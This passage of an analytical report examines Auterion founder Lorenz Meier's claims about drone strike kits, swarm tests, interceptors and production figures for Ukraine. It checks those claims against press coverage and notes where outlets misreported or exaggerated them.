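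| July 2026 | More than 100,000 systems | Total for 2026; orders or shipments not specified | Meier, in Biggs |
| September 2026 | More than 5,000 long-range drones | Ordered; first ones built, the rest due by mid-2027 | Auterion and Airlogix, in *Deutsche Serienproduktion* |

Auterion's 2025 shipments of over 30,000 kits would cover most or all of the Pentagon order, though Meier's total does not show how many reached Ukraine. The shipments equal about 1.5% of the number of drones Ukraine built in 2024.

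The 2026 total of 100,000 systems is harder to support. When Meier gave it, he named two contracts, one for 50,000 Shrikes and one for 5,000 long-range drones. That leaves at least 45,000 systems without a known buyer, because some of the long-range drones belong to 2027. The Pentagon's February order could not fill the gap even if Auterion had won all 30,000 drones. *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives the venture's planned output as several thousand a year, which agrees with the German order but not with the 30,000 drones in McElroy's article. Auterion may well have other customers that it has not named.

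Janes, the defence publisher Rozouvan writes for, relied on an Auterion representative for everything in its report on the Shrike deliveries except the German funding, which came from a defence source, so the report is only a partial check on the company's claims. *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal* (Lunden, 2026) also cites the companies as saying that deliveries of the long-range drones had started.

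Meier's ambitions go well beyond these orders. Asked in Munich in 2025 where the Rheinmetall partnership would be in five years, he answered, "A million drones that are ready to go". If drones need replacing every two or three years, as he writes in his essay, keeping a million ready means buying 330,000 to 500,000 a year, even if none are used. Western governments were not close to buying that many. "Large-scale contracts are not coming through", according to *Cost, speed and scale*, a July 2026 comment from the London defence institute RUSI. The German orders are an exception, but those drones go to Ukraine rather than into a Western stockpile.

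### From three drones to hundreds

Auterion's swarm demonstrations have been much smaller than the strikes Meier describes. In November 2025 the company took part in a US Army exercise in Hawaii with Kestrel drones, small quadcopters from another manufacturer. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025), an account by an Auterion manager, describes a 24-hour effort to fit them with Skynode S. The swarm grew to 20 drones. According to *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan), an operator in one run marked four vehicles on the video, and the drones then attacked them without further steering.

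In a December demonstration in Munich, eight FPV drones attacked while two fixed-wing drones did reconnaissance. The ten came from three manufacturers, which is the best evidence for Meier's claim that Nemyx works with drones from different manufacturers. He has also mentioned a swarm of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps.

The test with live warheads was the smallest. Auterion (2026) announced that on 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets at the same time. Each drone carried a charge that forms a metal slug to pierce armour. Members of four American services watched, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) links the event to the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. Auterion called it a global first, so the "payloads" that the Munich drones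 carried a month earlier were presumably not live. Three hits from three drones show that the method can work, but are too few to show how often it does, since three drones that each hit only 37% of the time would all hit in about one trial out of twenty.

Meier told Rozouvan that the software "scales significantly beyond current tests" and that its design supports hundreds of drones. Even if the software can handle that many, the swarm could still fail in flight. Any two drones in a swarm can collide or chase the same target. Three drones make three pairs, 20 make 190 and 300 make 44,850. Good software ignores most pairs because distant drones don't interfere with each other, but a strike brings many drones to one place. They also have to share radio frequencies that an enemy is trying to jam. Auterion's drones communicate directly with one another, which Meier argues scales better than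 sending everything through a ground station. This does remove a single point of failure, but only a large test can show whether 300 drones can coordinate this way under jamming.

### One person, several strikes

Meier said in Auterion's announcement of the Munich demonstration that "software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions", because modern combat is "simply too fast for manual coordination". With three targets, as in Florida, the operator's approval can be real control, because a person can look at each target, decide, and keep all three in mind while the drones fly.

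An operator who takes ten seconds to check each target needs half a minute for three and 50 minutes for 300. An army that wants its drones to arrive together would have to mark targets long in advance, employ many more people to check them, or let one person approve whole groups. Marking targets in advance leaves more time between the decision and the strike. Employing more people partly offsets the labour that swarms are supposed to save. Group approval is quick, but the person approves a list or an area and may never look at an individual vehicle.

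If a person has approved ten vehicles as targets, it hardly matters whether the drones decide among themselves which one attacks which vehicle, or which takes over when the enemy shoots one down. But it matters a great deal what a spare drone does once all ten are destroyed. If it may look for an eleventh, the software is choosing a target, which Auterion's stated rule that a human designates every target would forbid.

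Another manufacturer has already tested the looser arrangement. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target using a map drawn by a person, who had therefore decided on a place rather than a specific target. With Auterion's launcher, a person still decides on the target but can be further from the scene. Any vehicle with the company's technology can send the launcher target data and trigger a single launch or a swarm. The person approving the strike may then be relying on data from another machine, whereas the navigator in 2024 tapped a truck on live video.

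After the Florida test, Meier said that the customer trusted the system enough to arm drones "not directly controlled by the operator", and called this "a historic level of trust". He was speaking in an interview that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted. His description is fair, and it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the operator's role has stayed the same.

### The turn to interceptors

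Interceptors are drones that destroy other drones in the air. Meier mentioned them as a possibility in 2024, and by July 2026 they were a main line of business. He told Biggs that even advanced air defences can miss cheap strike drones or run out of ammunition against them. In the first version, a soldier points the interceptor at an identified drone and launches it. Launchers and links to larger air defence systems would follow, and he suggested fixed installations on the roofs of airports, stadiums and government buildings.

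The German army has since tested an interceptor. *Auterion Developed Talon Interceptor With Rifle-Style Launch System* (Safronov, 2026) describes a fire-and-forget weapon that rams its target. Mistakes about a target usually matter less for interceptors than in a ground attack, since the target carries no people. The rooftop system Meier proposes is an exception because it would operate around airports, where many aircraft carry people.

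Auterion said, "Whether it's a single drone or a swarm, Talon can take on both". The company has not published Talon's specifications, but in its brochure for a similar hand-launched interceptor it claims a hit probability above 80%, a range of 5 kilometres and a reload time under a minute. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, ten have about an 11% chance of stopping all ten attackers. Firing two at each attacker raises the chance to 66%. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone Russia uses in mass attacks, covers about 3 kilometres in a minute, so a soldier who needs the full minute to reload gets at most two shots before it passes overhead. Stopping a swarm would take many soldiers or a launcher like the Nemyx VLS, which as of November was available only to the first companies integrating it.

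Speed is another difficulty. Meier told McElroy in February that interceptors had to become faster to catch Shaheds. The interceptor in the brochure reaches 60 metres per second (216 kilometres an hour), slightly faster than an ordinary Shahed. Russia now also sends jet-powered versions, called Geran, which can outrun that interceptor. In late November, Murdoch (2026) called these faster drones a growing challenge for Ukraine's air defences in *New Swedish interceptor takes aim at Russia's jet-powered Geran drones*.

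The deadlines for Meier's main forecasts had not passed by early December 2026. He told McElroy in February that the best way to defeat a drone was "another drone swarm" and that the world would probably reach that point within 18 months, or by August 2027. By December he had a launcher and an interceptor to offer for such a fight, but the tests his company had described used swarms against ground targets, not against other swarms. In the interview that MEXC reposted, he also said that the United States might deploy Nemyx as soon as the end of 2026.

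Meier told Biggs that drone threats "will be a mitigated risk over the next few years" but gave no firm date. NATO members had committed to spending $40 billion on counter-drone systems over five years, but the threat had not yet receded. In November the European Union pledged €70 million for security in the Black Sea after a series of deadly drone attacks there.

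## Where he speaks and how outlets report him

Meier gives many of his interviews when Auterion has something to announce. He spoke to the trade site Breaking Defense the week Skynode S appeared, to the *Financial Times* about the Pentagon's 33,000 kits, and to the online show TBPN as Auterion closed a $130 million funding round. Other hosts work on defence policy or invest in defence technology. *Drones and the Future of War* (2025) is a podcast from FPRI, a Philadelphia foreign-policy institute, and *Lorenz Meier* is from CEPA, a Washington think tank. IQT (In-Q-Tel), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, also has a podcast. In Germany, DLD's *Lorenz Meier* lists a talk at a Munich technology conference, and Table.Media's *Lorenz Meier* (2026) profiles him in a policy briefing.

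| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Main claim or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | *Forbes* | Interview | Other firms will write cargo and inspection apps |
| June 2022 | Swiss Economic Forum | Award speech | Cargo drones replace diesel vans |
| Probably 2023 | DLD, Munich | Stage talk | Host's topic: business uses and security |
| June 2024 | Breaking Defense, in UNDEF | Video interview | A person picks the target; the rest is automatic |
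| September 2024 | DroneLife, in Magill | Interview | Companies must not withhold technology from democracies |
| 2024 | Swissinfo | Reply to reporters | Supplying democracies is a moral obligation |
| November 2024 | *Wall Street Journal*, in Marson and Michaels | Interview | Guidance is old; the low price is new |
| February 2025 | Munich, with Rheinmetall | Stage announcement | NATO's drones need a common language |
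| July 2025 | *Financial Times*, in Euromaidan Press | Interview | 33,000 kits will reach Ukraine by the end of the year |
| August 2025 | IQT | Podcast, two parts | Host's topic: the company's history and the war in Ukraine |
| August 2025 | FPRI | Podcast | Host's topic: lessons from Ukraine for Taiwan |
| September 2025 | TBPN, in TBPN Digest | Interview | Armies need an open system like Android |
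| Undated | CEPA | Podcast | Host's topic: how Western militaries must adapt |
| February 2026 | *The National*, in McElroy | Interview in Munich | The best defence against a drone is a swarm |
| April 2026 | Table.Media | Portrait | Host's topic: why Germany is catching up in drones |
| July 2026 | Resilience Media, in Biggs | Interview | Auterion is moving into interceptors |

### What the podcasts and talks add

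IQT (2025) dates the two parts of its conversation to 12 and 19 August. Clayton Williams of IQT's London office spoke with Meier and Rob Rainhart, Auterion's chief operating officer. The first part covers the path from student project to defence supplier and the rules for dual-use technology. In the second, Meier describes leading operations in Kyiv. According to IQT's description, the episode also mentions that Ukraine raised its monthly drone production from 20,000 to 200,000.

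The description omits the source of those figures and how long the increase took, but the higher one is plausible, since 200,000 drones a month amounts to 2.4 million a year, somewhat above the CSIS figure for 2024. At that rate, the Pentagon's 33,000 Auterion kits would equip about five days of Ukrainian production.

Meier had visited Ukraine seven times by September 2025 and kept teams stationed in Europe, according to TBPN Digest. He told the show that Auterion's main commercial problem was teaching the Pentagon how to build autonomous systems into its forces, more than the technology itself. He also described the company's expansion in Taiwan as a move closer to the next major threat. Auterion's list of press releases shows a partnership with NCSIST, Taiwan's state weapons developer, before the July 2025 contract for the kits. The company therefore already had a commercial interest in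 Taiwan when FPRI asked Meier in August 2025 what Taiwan could learn from Ukraine.

Auterion also uses its combat record in Ukraine to attract other buyers. "We develop systems by first proving them in combat", Meier told McElroy, and the company then approaches governments for contracts. *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025) quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that NATO countries want technology that the war has hardened. This is a reasonable way to develop a weapon, but it gives him a commercial reason to describe its performance in Ukraine favourably.

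The DLD talk differs from Meier's other appearances. He shared the stage with Benedikt Franke, chief executive of the Munich Security Conference. DLD links Meier to only one of its events, the 2023 conference, so the talk probably took place the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Even so, the session description mentions the potential for business applications before security, which matches his other public statements from the period. Three years later, he signed the Airlogix deal for strike drones in Munich during Franke's conference.

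### Who asks what

Trade reporters mostly ask what the product does and who can buy it. Magill, for example, asked whether Skynode S could help American manufacturers avoid Chinese parts and whether the Pentagon had put it on its approved list. It had not, but Meier was confident that it soon would. The article reports without comment that Meier called the system "not just combat-tested" but "combat-proven", though he said he could not give precise details of its use in the war.

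Meier can still reveal more when asked about the product than when asked about principle. In the Breaking Defense interview, which UNDEF reposted, he said that getting Skynode S to work had taken "a very intense six months". By that account, the work began around the end of 2023, about four months before Auterion emailed the Swiss broadcasters, if the email dates from April 2024.

The same interview mentions an upgrade that would home in on radio and radar signals. A crew could load a library of enemy transmissions, launch the drone in the general direction of a radar or jammer, and leave the drone to find it. Meier said Auterion was not picking targets autonomously, because doing so raised "a whole new set of ethical considerations". But with this upgrade, a person would choose a type of signal and a rough direction, and the software would choose the individual transmitter. American anti-radar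 missiles have worked this way since the 1980s, so Meier could defend the upgrade as established practice. It would be much harder to reconcile with Auterion's 2026 promise that a human operator designates every target.

Policy podcast hosts ask what armies should learn from Ukraine and tend to accept Meier's premise. CEPA's description says that Western militaries "need to radically rethink their approach", and Auterion tells its customers the same thing. Both of IQT's guests ran Auterion. Marson and Michaels, by contrast, also interviewed a Ukrainian competitor and the analyst Samuel Bendett, who wondered whether the new drones would "exist in numbers to make an impact".

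Meier has said the least to the Swiss public broadcasters, which asked whether he should be selling weapons technology at all. He declined to comment directly to RTS and SRF, then gave Swissinfo his moral argument without saying which other countries it covered. Those reports contain the most criticism of the company, including from a former colleague, so his fullest interviews rarely include the hardest questions.

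### Money between hosts and Auterion

Rheinmetall, which later bought a stake in Auterion, is the clearest case of a financial tie. But the audience could see that its stage appearance with Meier was a joint sales announcement.

IQT is harder to judge because it is an investor. Orrick's *Auterion Raises $130 Million Series B Financing* (2025), a notice from the law firm that represented Auterion, names Bessemer Venture Partners as lead investor, joined by Lakestar, Mosaic Ventures and Costanoa Ventures. None of these investors hosted the podcasts or talks above. IQT's summary of the quarter in which it interviewed Meier lists three new portfolio companies, and Auterion is not among them. No IQT investment in Auterion is documented, but one can't be ruled out because IQT's *The In-Q-Tel Mission* says that it never announces some of its investments.

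IQT and Auterion share a customer in the US military. IQT exists to bring commercial technology to American intelligence agencies, and in that same quarter it took on the US Army as a partner. Auterion sells to the Pentagon, and Orrick says $25 million of the funding round came from the lender Rochefort, with Pentagon backing and without Auterion giving up any shares. An IQT host therefore has little reason to press Meier on whether the American military should buy Auterion's products.

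### Killer robots and a $15 computer

The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its November 2024 report "Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies", and the article opens by saying that killer robots have arrived. The next sentence describes the navigator who tapped the ammunition truck. A reader who stops at the headline will think the drones choose their own targets. The subheading is more accurate about the guidance but says the drones "can't be electronically jammed", although the article later reports Vyriy's video being jammed.

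Auterion does not seem to mind this vocabulary. Its press page lists a Bloomberg item titled "What a Killer Drone Swarm Looks Like Up Close" alongside the company's own announcements.

Three days after the *Journal* report, Demkivskyi (2024) summarized it for the news site Ukrainska Pravda in *Ukrainian companies to produce thousands of autopiloted drones*, but conflated two competitors. Demkivskyi writes that Skynode "costs only US$15" and implies that Vyriy's drones run on it. In the *Journal* report, the $15 computer is Vyriy's, and Skynode cost roughly 30 times as much. Demkivskyi also omits that Vyriy's nine-in-ten success rate applies only once the autopilot has engaged.

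### The 33,000 kits

The *Financial Times* interview of July 2025 travelled further than any other. RT's *US to supply Ukraine with advanced drone swarm technology*, from the Russian state broadcaster, turned the kits, which go into other companies' drones, into 33,000 drones that Auterion had developed. TBPN Digest has Auterion operating 33,000 drones across Ukraine, which would make a software supplier one of the larger forces in the war. (It also calls its founder "Lawrence".)

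Several outlets overstated what the kits let a drone do. Khomenko writes in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* that they create "fully autonomous platforms". UNN's *Ukraine to receive tens of thousands of AI drone kits* uses the phrase "autonomous combat platforms". The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal* also calls the drones autonomous, but reports Meier's assurance that human operators keep final authority over targets. Auterion is partly responsible for the stronger wording, because its June 2024 release used much the same phrase.

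Some outlets also linked the kits to interceptor drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* describes them as "designed primarily to equip interceptor drones", and the headline in Euromaidan Press says they will help Ukraine target Russia's drones. Meier doesn't mention interceptors in any of the quotations in these articles, and Auterion's announcement called the product "strike kits". The confusion probably arose because Russia had launched more than 700 aerial weapons on 9 July alone and President Zelensky had just called for 1,000 interceptors a day. The *Financial Times* may have suggested the connection, since several outlets made it. A year later, Biggs reported interceptors as a new direction for Auterion, which would be strange if tens of thousands of its computers had already gone into them.

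Khomenko calculated that at 70 to 80% effectiveness the kits could bring down 23,000 to 26,000 enemy drones. The multiplication is right, but the estimate assumes that every kit goes into an interceptor and that each interceptor gets close enough to a Shahed to attack it. Most FPV strike drones are too slow to catch a Shahed.

Even Meier's quoted words vary between reports, probably because they were translated into Ukrainian and back. Katsimon quotes him as saying "we're now shipping tens of thousands", while in Khomenko's version Auterion is only "scaling up to" that number. The Kyiv Independent quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that Auterion was helping Ukraine move to "AI-based targeting and swarming". RBC-Ukraine changed this to "target-specific missions", which drops the suggestion that software takes part in the targeting, so anyone studying what Meier thinks a drone should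 decide needs The Kyiv Independent's version.

### Percentages without their conditions

In 2024 The Decoder reported the 100% hit rate together with Meier's caveat that it would probably fall. The summary box at the top of the same article left out the caveat and changed the first deployments to "tests". The Decoder's *Ukraine's drone lessons spur Rheinmetall and US firm to standardize autonomous tech*, published after the two companies announced their partnership, repeats the version from the box. Calling the deployments tests makes the number sound more reliable than it was, because a test suggests controlled conditions and a known number of attempts.

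Other outlets altered Auterion's claim of "over 90%". The Defense Post (2024) reported it as "up to 90 percent", which turns the company's minimum into a maximum. iHLS attributes the figure to another news site, Interesting Engineering, so a manufacturer's claim looks like a journalist's finding. Auterion had also promised cheap "combat drones", and DroneDJ apparently read "combat" as a verb in its 2024 headline, *The anti-jamming tech helping Ukraine combat drones at the cost of smartphones*. The headline describes a defence against drones, but the article's second paragraph correctly describes a weapon for destroying ground targets.

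Some sites avoid such mistakes by copying press releases. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* reprints Auterion's release on the Florida swarm test almost word for word, including Meier's remark that the aim is "collapsing the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it). The reprint adds no evidence that the test went as Auterion described.

*The National*'s article of February 2026 contains the largest discrepancy in a production figure. McElroy wrote that Auterion was starting production of "a planned 30,000 drones" within weeks of founding its venture with Airlogix. The venture's known contract is for more than 5,000, though the 30,000 may have been a long-term ambition, since McElroy called it planned. hartpunkt's *Kampf in der Tiefe* (2026) reported the beginning of series production on 3 September, more than six months after the signing. McElroy also wrote that Meier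 expects widespread use of military drones by late 2027. Ukraine was already using them by the million, and the quotation that follows is a much more specific forecast, about swarms fighting other drones.
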